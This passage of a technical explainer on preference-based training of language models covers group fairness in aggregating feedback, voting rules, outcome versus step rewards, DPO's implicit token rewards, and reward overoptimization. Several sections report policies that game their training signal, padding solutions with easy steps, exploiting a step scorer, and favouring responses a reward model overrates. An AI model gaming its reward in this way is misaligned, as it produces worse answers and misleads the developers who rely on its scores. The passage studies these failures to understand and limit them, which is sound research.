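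They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. They trained on one simulated comparison per person and measured the results on held-out ratings. In the worst-served group, distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning with a single policy for everyone. Coffee is a favourable case, because one person's choice does not affect anyone else. The method's strongest guarantee also requires members of a group to have similar preferences. If knowing someone's group does little to predict what they want, the worst-case guarantee is no better than for a single policy.

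The system has to know which groups a user belongs to, both in training and in use. A student may not want to tell a chatbot about family income, and a company's inferring it from past conversations raises privacy questions. Developers also have to name the groups in advance, so the method does not protect a minority they overlook.

Some methods go further and learn a reward for each person. No one person supplies enough comparisons to train a reward model from scratch, so these methods typically learn a few shared reward components and estimate each person's weights on them from a handful of choices. Halpern and colleagues warn that such personalisation can narrow the information people see and reinforce the views they already hold. Personalisation also doesn't protect people outside the conversation. A user who wants to cut down a stop sign would prefer the unsafe answer, and a reward fitted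 to that user alone would favour it even though it endangers other drivers.

### Protecting the worst-off group

When everyone must share one policy, developers can choose the policy whose worst-served group does best. In the Pell Grant example, this rule would keep the information in the answer, because the poorer students lose 10 points when it is left out.

The rule can leave everyone else much worse off. Suppose one policy is worth 9 points to 95% of users and 3 to the rest, while another is worth 4 to everyone. Protecting the worst-off group means choosing the second policy, which lowers the average from 8.7 to 4. A compromise is to maximise the product of everyone's scores, which economists call Nash welfare. This favours equality, but a large enough gain for the majority can still outweigh a small loss for the minority. In the survey's example, an answer worth 2 to everyone beats one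 worth 3 to half and 1 to the other half, although their averages are equal.

Separately fitted reward models do not provide the values these rules need, because a Bradley–Terry score has no fixed zero point and its unit depends on the judges. Protecting the worst-off group requires comparing values between groups, but a score of 2 from one group's model and a score of 3 from another's do not show which group is worse off. Developers would have to fix a common scale, for example by asking both groups to rate the same reference answers. Nash welfare needs only a meaningful zero point for each group, not a common unit, because doubling all of one group's values multiplies the product for every policy by the same factor and leaves the best policy unchanged.

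Developers would also need more than one comparison from each person. An even split may come from people who don't care which answer they get, or from two camps with strong and opposite preferences. If each person judges two similar pairs, indifferent people will be consistent about half the time, and members of the two camps nearly always. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of judge and how common each type is. Response times can supply some of the same information.

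### Who chooses the rule

One reply to these criticisms is that a single policy has to settle disagreements somehow, and every way of doing so has faults. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved a version of this in 1951. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) sets out Arrow's conditions for a rule that combines rankings. One is that the group's choice between A and B should depend only on how individuals rank those two. Borda count broke this condition when removing C reversed the order of A and B. Arrow showed that, with three or more options, a rule can satisfy this condition and respect unanimity for every possible set of rankings only if it always follows one person.

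This reply is correct, so a violated axiom is not enough reason to reject a method. Developers have to compare the faults of the available rules and decide which matter most for the task. Disagreement about whether a dose is safe usually comes from error, and a pharmacist's judgement should count for more than that of a majority of hurried labellers. People may disagree about how formal an answer should be without anyone being wrong, and Borda count may suit most of them because it favours compromise. A rule that ignores how strongly people feel is a poor choice if a few people could lose a great deal.

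Developers who treat the fit as a purely technical step leave the voting rule unexamined, and the reply does not justify that. Halpern and colleagues point out that many developers reduce the votes on each pair to a single majority label before fitting the reward model, to remove noise. This changes the voting rule from Borda count to Copeland's rule, which ranks answers by how many others they beat by majority. In the example with 60% and 40% of judges, A beats both of the others by majority, so whoever wrote the cleaning script moved A from second place to first, probably without knowing it. Developers make similar choices when they hire labellers, instruct them and select the pairs to show them, and the chatbot's future users seldom have a say in these choices.

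## Scoring the whole response or each token

A score normally applies to a finished response. The policy chose hundreds of tokens to write that response, and the training algorithm has to adjust the probability of each one. Working out how much each token contributed to the result is called credit assignment. An outcome reward gives the algorithm one number for the complete response, while a process reward gives it a number for each step, such as a line of a calculation.

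### What the optimiser receives

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, describe text generation as a decision process with one decision per token. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, the action $a_t$ is the next token, and the new state is the old text with that token added. In standard training with PPO, the reward for the token at position $t$ of a response with $T$ tokens is in essence

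$$R_t=-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}\;+\;\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } t<T,\\ r(x,y) & \text{if } t=T.\end{cases}$$

The logarithm is the token's share of the KL penalty, and the learned score $r(x,y)$ appears only at the last token. Suppose a response has 200 tokens and a score of 2, and $\beta$ is 0.1. A token that is now twice as likely under the policy as under the reference policy receives a penalty of $0.1\times\log 2$, or about 0.07. The first 199 tokens receive only small penalties or bonuses of this kind, and the 200th also receives the score of 2. The reward model therefore scores the response as a single choice, while the algorithm optimises it token by token.

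### How one score spreads over the tokens

Leaving the KL term aside, the basic policy-gradient update follows the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-b\big)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big],$$

where $b$ is a baseline such as the average score of several responses to the same prompt. Each term in the sum is the change to the policy that would make one token more likely. The difference $r(x,y)-b$, called the advantage, multiplies all of them equally.

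In the earlier group of eight answers with two correct ones, every token of a correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and every token of a wrong answer has −0.58. Suppose some answers include the needless sentence "This is a classic type of problem". If it appears in one correct answer and three wrong ones, its advantages cancel, since $1.73-3\times0.58$ is about zero. If it appears in both correct answers and two wrong ones, they add up to +2.31, and the update makes the sentence more likely even though it didn't help solve the problem.

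Such luck evens out over many groups, because the average push on a sentence that has no effect on the reward is zero. The update is right on average but noisy, and a longer response adds noise because it contains more choices. A reward for accuracy alone also doesn't train the policy to drop the needless sentence.

PPO reduces the noise with a second model, the critic, which predicts the final score from the text so far. If the prediction rises from 1.0 to 1.6 after a warning about the kidneys, the warning gets about 0.6 points of credit, while a sentence that leaves the prediction unchanged gets none. But the critic is trained on the same final scores, so it needs many responses to learn which passages lead to high scores. Group relative policy optimisation does not use a critic.

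A single pass-or-fail result also carries at most one bit of information, however long the response, and only 0.08 bits on average if the policy solves the problem 1% of the time. At that success rate, all eight answers in a group fail 92% of the time, and the policy then learns nothing about the task from the group. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) counted the prompts on which every sampled answer failed. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, these prompts made up 45.6% of the MATH training problems before training and 39.9% after one pass through the data. On the harder DAPO-MATH set, the share fell only from 82.9% to 78.2%. On such prompts, only the KL penalty still changes the policy, moving it back towards the reference policy.

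### Why score the finished response

Despite these problems, there are good reasons to score whole responses. People judge finished text, or at least complete statements in it. Few labellers could say what the word "not" in "Do not take ibuprofen with this tablet" is worth by itself. Some qualities also exist only in the whole response, such as whether the spelling is consistent or whether a proof covers every case.

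An outcome reward also doesn't depend on the method used. Suppose three boxes hold 12 pencils each, and someone takes 2 out of every box. A reference solution might calculate $3\times12=36$, $3\times2=6$ and $36-6=30$. Another solution calculates $12-2=10$ and $3\times10=30$. An outcome reward gives both full marks. Under a process reward that compares each step with the reference solution, the shorter solution gets half marks, because the 30 matches a reference step but the 10 doesn't. A policy might find a better method than the one in the reference solution, and rewarding it for matching the reference steps would train it to stop using that method.

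### Different token rewards, the same choices

A comparison of two complete responses depends only on their totals. If each token has its own reward, the Bradley–Terry probability of preferring response $y$ to $y'$ is

$$P(y\succ y'\mid x)=\sigma\Big(\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)-\sum_t r(s'_t,a'_t)\Big).$$

Suppose one reward function gives the four tokens of a response 0, 0, 0 and 3 points, and another gives them 1, 1, 0 and 1. Both add up to 3, so both predict that the response will be preferred 73% of the time over one with a total of 2. The last token gets all of the points under the first function and a third of them under the second, but no number of comparisons between complete responses can show which is right.

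Switching between these functions is a case of potential shaping. The differences between them, 1, 1, 0 and −2, are the changes in a potential that starts at 0, rises to 1 and 2, stays at 2 and returns to 0. In text, every redistribution that keeps the total of each complete response has this form. A given prefix can arise in only one way, so its potential can equal the extra reward that the redistribution has given by that point. Rafailov and colleagues show that token rewards related in this way predict the same choices. How points are spread over tokens therefore affects how quickly and reliably a policy learns, but not which policy is best.

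Comparing unfinished fragments would narrow down the possible scores for each token, as it does for robots. But labellers can rarely judge half a sentence, because its value depends on how it ends.

### The token rewards inside direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains a policy directly on comparisons. It uses the closed-form solution to write the reward as $\beta\log\big(\pi^{*}(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ plus a constant for each prompt, which cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. Replacing $\pi^{*}$ with the policy in training gives a loss that developers can compute directly. For a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, it is

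$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\Big).$$

This is the reward-model loss with a log ratio of probabilities in place of the score. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the log ratio is a sum over tokens:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

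Each term acts as an implicit reward for one token. With $\beta=0.1$, a token whose probability rose from 20% to 40% has an implicit reward of +0.07. If the probability instead fell from 20% to 2%, the implicit reward is −0.23.

Rafailov and colleagues work out what these terms measure when the policy is optimal. Write $V^{*}(s)$ for the value of a prefix, which is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the average of $\exp(\text{remaining reward}/\beta)$ over the reference policy's continuations. Then

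$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=r(s_t,a_t)+V^{*}(s_{t+1})-V^{*}(s_t).$$

If the score comes only at the end, the implicit reward of an earlier token is how much that token changes the value, or prospects, of the response. That value depends on what the reference policy would have written next.

A made-up example shows the consequence. Each phrase counts as one token, and $\beta$ is 1. Half of the reference policy's answers to the ibuprofen question begin with "Yes", and the other half begin with "That depends on the tablet", which is worth 2 points. In one version, "Yes" is always followed by "that's fine", worth 0. In another, "Yes" is followed by "that's fine" half the time and by "but only with some tablets", worth 2, the other half.

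| Phrase in "Yes, that's fine" | "Yes" always leads to "that's fine" | "Yes" leads to it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | −1.43 | −0.32 |
| "that's fine" | 0 | −1.43 |
| Total | −1.43 | −1.76 |

Both columns have the same words and the same scores for the complete answers. A pharmacist would object to "that's fine" in both. But when nothing else could follow "Yes", the whole penalty falls on "Yes", because that word already determined the rest of the answer. This is useful for training, because the policy can still avoid "Yes", but it doesn't show a reader where the error is.

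With a finite dataset, the policy may not reach even these values. Rafailov and colleagues tested the idea on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. In a correct summary of a post about a job offer, they changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. The implicit rewards changed mainly at the two errors. The evidence is a handful of examples, and Rafailov and colleagues call for a larger study.

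Averaged over the reference policy's own responses, the implicit reward can never be above zero, and in the left-hand column it averages −0.43, so its sign doesn't show whether a response is good or bad. Developers often fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred responses before DPO. Rafailov and colleagues show that those responses should then become less likely on average during DPO, even as the gap between preferred and rejected responses widens.

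Searching more widely for responses with high implicit rewards can also make the results worse. Rafailov and colleagues used beam search, which keeps several promising partial responses at each token and extends them all. GPT-4 judged the summaries against the preferred ones in the dataset, and win rates were 10 to 15% higher when the search kept five partial responses instead of one. When it kept more than five, the summaries became much longer and the win rates fell.

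Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T-REG*, argue that DPO's token rewards often lack direct guidance, and they use a language model to provide it. They prompt the model to rewrite a response to make it better, then to make it worse, and compare the probability of each original token under the two prompts. A token three times as likely under the "better" prompt gets a reward of 0.25 on a scale from −0.5 to 0.5. DPO still learns from the comparisons, but an extra term makes tokens with positive rewards more likely and tokens with negative rewards less likely. Zhou and colleagues report that this raised win rates over DPO by up to 3.8 points on one test of instruction following and up to 4.4 points on another. The guidance depends on the model's assessment of what "better" means, so it adds information only where that assessment is sound.

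### Whether totals contain enough information

The case for process rewards often rests on the intuition that a total hides too much. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that it hides less than it seems to. In their setting, a learner has $n$ recorded runs of $H$ steps each and sees only the total reward of each run. It chooses the step rewards $\hat r$ whose sums best match those totals. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy $\pi$ then satisfies

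$$\big|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)\big|\;\lesssim\;H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

$J(\pi)$ is the true average total reward of the policy $\pi$, between 0 and 1, and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is its average total reward according to the fitted rewards. $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one. $\lesssim$ leaves out constant factors. The coverage coefficient $C$ is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often $\pi$ takes that action in that state to how often the policy that produced the data did.

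Methods that use every step's reward also need data in proportion to $C$. Outcome supervision is therefore no harder statistically, apart from factors that are powers of the length. Those factors can be large: under the bound, a task ten times as long could need 1,000 times as many runs. But the number of runs does not grow exponentially with length, which earlier analyses had suggested was possible.

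The proof relies on different runs passing through the same state. For example, a junction might have two roads in and two roads out, with runs that use all four combinations. If the fitted rewards overrate one road in compared with the other, the error will appear in the totals however the rewards for the roads out are adjusted, because both roads in lead to the same roads out.

Text has no such junctions, because each state contains the whole prefix. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that for language models $C$ is essentially the largest ratio between the probabilities that two policies give the same complete response. Elsewhere they say this ratio is usually prohibitively large. If a new policy makes each token of a 100-token response twice as likely as the old one did, the ratio for that response is $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. The KL penalty limits the average log ratio, but not the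 largest ratio.

Guarantees for step rewards use the same coefficient, so for text the two kinds of supervision remain formally equivalent, but neither guarantee is very informative. In practice, a model may learn more from a step label than the coefficient suggests. A model that learns that $3\times12=36$ is right in one solution can recognise it in any other, whatever text comes before it. The theorem would be more informative about text if it treated all prefixes that had correctly reached 36 as one state.

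The theorem also covers only recorded data, whereas a policy in reinforcement learning keeps producing new responses. It also assumes that the step rewards add up to the total. Labels that mark each correct step break this assumption, because a solution with nine correct steps and one fatal error gets nine points for its steps and none for its answer. Most experiments use process rewards of this kind, which change the goal.

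### Rewarding progress

Developers can also derive step rewards from outcomes. They stop a solution after some step, let a language model complete it many times, and count how often the completions reach the right answer. This estimates the step's Q-value, which is the expected reward after taking the step and then following a given policy $\mu$. Subtracting the expected reward before the step gives the step's advantage, which measures how much progress the step made.

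Jia and colleagues prove that using the advantages of any policy $\mu$ as rewards leaves the best policy unchanged, while using its Q-values can change it. In their counterexample, going left leads to a choice between 1 point and 0, and going right leads to a choice between $\tfrac23$ and $\tfrac12$. The policy $\mu$ goes left and takes the 0, and on the right it would take the $\tfrac12$.

| Route | True reward | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
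|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Left, then 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, then ⅔ | 0.67 | 1.17 | 0.67 |
| Right, then ½ | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The sum of Q-values is highest for the right turn, so a policy trained to maximize it would lose a third of a point. Going right has a Q-value of ½ because $\mu$ would earn ½ afterwards, and the Q-value of the next decision counts that reward again. Advantages avoid this double counting because they are changes in a potential, here the expected reward of $\mu$.

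The same double counting rewards long solutions. Suppose a solution has a 90% chance of success and the policy adds ten steps that only repeat what it has already established. Each added step has a Q-value of 0.9 and an advantage of zero, so the ten steps add 9 points to a sum of Q-values and nothing to a sum of advantages.

These guarantees require accurate advantages in every state the policy might reach. A success rate estimated from eight completions is typically off by 18 percentage points when the true rate is 50%. Many steps change the chance of success by less than that, so a developer needs far more completions or a model that averages over similar steps.

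### Experiments with step rewards

Two early studies made process supervision popular. Uesato and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared process and outcome supervision on GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems. Both gave similar error rates on final answers, and outcome supervision needed fewer labels. But getting the reasoning right as well required labels for each step or a reward model that imitated those labels. Their best system lowered the error rate on final answers from the previous best of 16.8% to 12.7%. Among solutions with the right answer, it lowered the share with faulty reasoning from 14.0% to 3.4%.

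Lightman and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected 800,000 human labels for steps in solutions to harder problems. A reward model trained on step labels, used to choose the best of 1,860 solutions to each problem, picked a correct one for 78% of problems, compared with 72% for a model trained on final answers. The two models had different training data, so the gap does not isolate the effect of labeling steps. The test also used the models only to choose among finished solutions. No policy was trained against the step scores, so the test does not show whether a policy would learn to exploit them.

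DeepSeek tried process rewards while developing R1 and listed them among its unsuccessful attempts. The developers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning. They also found it hard to tell whether an intermediate step was correct, because automatic labels were unreliable and human labels did not scale. A learned step scorer also invited reward hacking, and having to retrain it complicated the process. They still considered such models good at ranking finished answers, the use that Lightman and colleagues had tested. R1's success with outcome rewards shows that a large model can learn to reason without step labels, but not that it learned as efficiently as it could have.

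Small models may benefit more from them. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. Their process reward is the share of the model's steps that match calculations in the reference solution, so the shorter pencil solution would score lower. Their outcome reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They also tried weighted mixtures of the two. They used GPT-4o to help analyse errors, and examined the reasoning of four of the six models on 45 questions.

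| Reward | Correct answers, 1,319 questions | Valid reasoning, 45 questions | Deviation from the reference number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 33.1% | 56% | 3.0 |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% | 6.5 |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1% | 60% | 3.5 |
| 50% steps, 50% answer | 57.4% | – | – |
| 10% steps, 90% answer | 49.3% | – | – |
| Answer only | 53.8% | 40% | 3.6 |

Training with the process reward led to accuracy ten points higher than training with the outcome reward. This is evidence that partial marks help when a model often gets the whole answer wrong. Under the process reward, a solution with two of its three steps correct scores higher than one with none. The result isn't evidence about credit assignment, because the process reward averages the step checks into one number, and every token of a response still receives the same advantage.

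The accuracy came with worse reasoning. According to the abstract, training on steps alone gives higher step validity, but in the paper's own measurements that model's reasoning was the least valid of the four and the longest. Adding a 10% weight on the answer restored most of the reasoning quality and lowered accuracy by less than three points. Giving steps a 10% weight did worse than giving them none, which Palandye and colleagues attribute to conflicting signals. Chance differences between training runs could also explain this, and reasoning was judged on only 45 questions.

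### How policies exploit step scores

The policy in that experiment lengthened its solutions by adding steps that are easy to get right, which is the most familiar way to exploit a process reward. It did this even though Palandye and colleagues subtracted points when a solution had more than 1.5 times as many steps as the reference.

How well padding works depends on how the step scores combine. In this made-up example, a learned scorer gives each step a number between 0 and 1.

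| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, in six steps | 0.9 each | 5.4 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.9 |
| Wrong, in four steps | 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.9 | 2.9 | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| The same, plus four restatements of the problem | as above, then 1.0 each | 6.9 | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| Wrong, in one vague step | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

Summing the step scores lets padding lift the wrong solution above the correct one. Averaging them lets padding dilute the error and close most of the gap. Multiplying them removes the benefit of padding but penalises every sound step that scores below 1, so the solution with a single vague step beats the careful one. Taking the minimum ranks these four solutions sensibly, but it depends entirely on one score, so the vague solution would come first if the scorer rated its step 0.95.

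Agrawal and colleagues trained policies on the product of scores from a process reward model with 7 billion parameters. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters solved only 31.2% of GSM8K after this training, compared with 71.1% after training on final answers. A policy with 7 billion parameters performed about equally well under the two methods, solving 92.0% and 92.3% respectively.

One response that exploited the scorer shows what the scorer rewarded. The problem asks for the ratio of two areas in a figure of nested squares and circles. The response, set out in numbered steps, begins by restating the problem, which leaves nothing to mark wrong, and later makes a basic error that leads to a wrong answer. On a set of hard problems, responses from the policy trained on the product averaged 0.51 on the scorer used in training and 0.03 on a different one. Their average reward for correct answers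 was 0.017.

Agrawal and colleagues propose a gate to limit this. If some answers in a group are correct and others wrong, the policy learns only from correctness, but if all are wrong, it learns from step scores. Each token then receives the sum of the scores from its own step to the end, compared with the average of such sums in the group. Their experiments with the smaller policy separate the effect of the gate from that of giving each step its own credit. The averages below are over the study's six mathematics benchmarks.

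| Training signal | Average | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 24.8 | 71.1 | 39.8 |
| Final answers only, with a corrected algorithm (Dr. GRPO) | 26.6 | 71.8 | 44.4 |
| Product of step scores, always | 10.0 | 31.2 | 14.2 |
| Product of step scores, only when all answers fail | 26.7 | 71.0 | 39.6 |
| Separate credit for each step, always | 21.7 | 67.7 | 34.0 |
| Separate credit for each step, only when all answers fail | 27.8 | 72.1 | 41.6 |

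With the gate in place, separate credit for each step improved on a single product by about one point. The gate itself added six points or more, so not using the learned scorer on prompts the verifier could handle mattered more than assigning credit to individual steps. The full method also beats Dr. GRPO by only about one point, and most of its gain over the ordinary algorithm comes from one benchmark, AMC. The improvements of about 20% and 12% in the abstract are relative, and amount to roughly 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points for the smaller and larger policies.

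One weakness of the gate is that it relies on the step scorer when every answer fails, which happens mostly on hard problems. Agrawal and colleagues found that the scorer's judgements matched correctness fairly well on MATH-500 but poorly on harder sets, where many correct solutions got low scores. They also prove that shifting or stretching all the summed scores for a prompt does not affect training, which rules out one form of exploitation, but the proof does not cover adding steps. If every step scores 0.9, a six-step answer begins with a sum of 5.4 and a three-step answer with 2.7, so the early tokens of the longer answer receive more credit even if both answers are wrong.

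### Sharing out a learned score

Conversations seldom have reference solutions or step labels, so researchers have tried dividing the single learned score among the parts of a response. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *S2T-RLHF* that finer division is not always better. A preference is a noisy judgment of the whole response, and dividing it among hundreds of tokens can amplify the noise. They propose dividing the score among sentences first, because a sentence usually makes a complete point.

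Their method replaces each sentence with several variants and scores each altered response. If the score drops from 2.0 to 1.2 when the warning about the kidneys changes, the warning evidently affects the reward model's score. A calculation based on bargaining theory converts these effects into a share of the score for each sentence, and is designed to keep one prominent sentence from receiving the whole score. A small network then divides each sentence's share among its tokens. In principle, the shares add up to the original score, although in practice the researchers limit the adjustments to keep training stable.

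They trained a model with 9 billion parameters on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and tested versions that used only one of the two stages. Dividing the score only among tokens made early training less stable under aggressive settings, while training stayed comparatively stable when the score was divided only among sentences. The full method reached the highest reward but also moved furthest from the reference policy. A higher score from the reward model used in training doesn't show that the answers are better.

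Separate judges compared the finished policies. The table gives the shares of comparisons that the full method won and lost. The rest were ties.

| Opponent | GPT-4o-mini: won–lost | Another reward model: won–lost |
|---|---|---|
| One score for the whole response | 53.0–36.5% | 51.1–39.5% |
| Division among sentences only | 54.5–35.4% | 49.5–44.6% |
| Division among tokens only | 48.6–41.6% | 52.2–43.5% |

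The full method beat all three opponents with both judges, but which single stage came closer to it differed between judges. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the sentence-only version came no closer than ordinary training with one score. Stable training is therefore a stronger argument than better answers for treating sentences as the natural unit.

Scoring altered responses provides information that a single total lacks, but only about the reward model. If the reward model has learned to give higher scores to responses that open with a compliment, replacing the compliment lowers the score. Chen and colleagues' method therefore assigns part of the credit to the compliment, which gives the policy a more precise signal for learning to write compliments.

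## What the policy is pushed toward

Whether a reward comes once per response or in parts, its errors matter because training carries them into the model's answers and often enlarges them. The closed-form solution shows by how much. Dividing the best policy's probability for one response by its probability for another cancels the sum $Z(x)$ and leaves

$$\frac{\pi^{*}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^{*}(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\;\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\Big).$$

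### How β turns preferences into behaviour

With a Bradley–Terry score, the exponential of the gap between two responses' scores is the odds that a judge prefers the first. The best policy's odds of giving the first response rather than the second are those preference odds raised to the power $1/\beta$, multiplied by the reference policy's odds. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer answer A to answer B, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, and the reference policy gives the two equally often. At $\beta=0.1$, the best policy gives A $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, times as often as B.

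| β | How often the best policy gives A rather than B | Effect of a scoring error of 1 on a response's odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | × 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 69% | × 7.4 |
| 0.2 | 88% | × 148 |
| 0.1 | 98% | × 22,026 |

At $\beta=1$, the policy gives each answer as often as labellers prefer it. At $\beta=0.1$, the answer that 40% of them preferred almost disappears, whether those labellers had different tastes or were the only ones to notice a mistake in A. Training seldom reaches the exact optimum, so real shifts are usually smaller, but in the same direction.

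### Why training finds rare errors

Suppose all responses to a prompt are equally good, and the reward model scores them equally except for one kind, which it overrates by 1 point. The reference policy writes that kind once in 10,000 responses. At $\beta=0.1$, the best policy writes it 69% of the time. In a test on 10,000 pairs of the reference policy's responses, only about two pairs would contain the error, so the developers would probably miss it.

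Underrating a kind of response does much less harm than overrating one. If the reward model scores one kind of response 1 point too low, the policy stops writing it, but plenty of equally good responses remain. A reward model that is right on average can therefore still mislead a policy, because training pushes the policy toward the responses that the reward model overrates.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, separate two effects of such errors. In the milder one, the score is the true quality plus independent random noise, and both follow a bell curve. The real share of a response's advantage is then

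$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})+\operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

If the noise in the score varies as much as the quality does, a response that scores 4 points above average is on average only 2 points better. Higher-scoring responses still tend to be better.

Quality falls only if the reward model's errors get worse as the policy moves away from familiar text, as happens when the reward model measures length instead of accuracy. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the declines they measured to such errors. They add that overly long answers were a real problem in their other experiments.

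### Measuring the decline

People cannot score a policy's answers at every stage of training, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, taken from the InstructGPT work, in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimised against a proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

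They did this with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, which writes $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a'-b'\log d).$$

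The coefficients $a$ and $a'$ set the early gains, and $b$ and $b'$ set how fast errors reduce them. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=a/2b$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The curve for reinforcement learning falls more slowly and reaches zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with $n$ up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

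Larger proxies and more comparisons delayed the decline, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The study measures only the gap between the proxy and its labels. If the labellers approve of wrong answers, the gold score contains that error too.

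Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes it as remarkably consistent across alignment methods and model sizes. What has changed is the account of data, for which Gao and colleagues found no clean rule. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the true reward of each possible response as a random draw from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. A dataset of $M$ comparisons mentions at most $2M$ responses, and the best of $N$ such draws lies at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the average. They prove that no policy can gain more than

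$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence the policy may use and $p$ is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Past the point where $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the reference policy cannot raise the attainable gain and only exposes the policy to more errors.

Increasing the number of comparisons $M$ from 600 to 300,000, a factor of 500, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. Aouad and colleagues tested that range with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, too close to separate the two logarithmic forms, although $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit better for the larger proxies. The experiments selected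 or reweighted responses from a fixed policy instead of training one.

### When the errors have heavy tails

A KL penalty is supposed to keep the policy where the reward model is reliable. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether it succeeds depends on how rare the reward model's very large errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values are not exponentially rare, as with wealth or earthquake damage, and light-tailed if they are, as with the bell curve.

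Suppose a policy behaves like the reference policy except that it occasionally writes a worthless response that the reward model overrates by $t$ points. It does so just often enough to raise its average score by 10 points. The reference policy writes such a response with probability $1/t^2$ in the heavy-tailed column and $e^{-t}$ in the light-tailed column.

| Overrated by | How often the policy writes it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
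|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 points | 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 points | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

When the errors are heavy-tailed, the policy can reach any average score with almost no KL divergence, and its answers are no better than before. When they are light-tailed, the same gain always requires a KL divergence of about 10. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value is unbounded, then relaxing the penalty can make the true value of the best policy arbitrarily high.

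Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and both looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model overrated. A policy that used the best sequence they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 points. The other condition, that the error is independent of quality, is harder to meet. If longer answers tend to be better, for example, an error that grows with length is not independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence probably fails in practice. Bounded rewards, such as the 0 or 1 from an answer key, rule out this failure but not ordinary mistakes.

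### From judges' habits to the policy's habits

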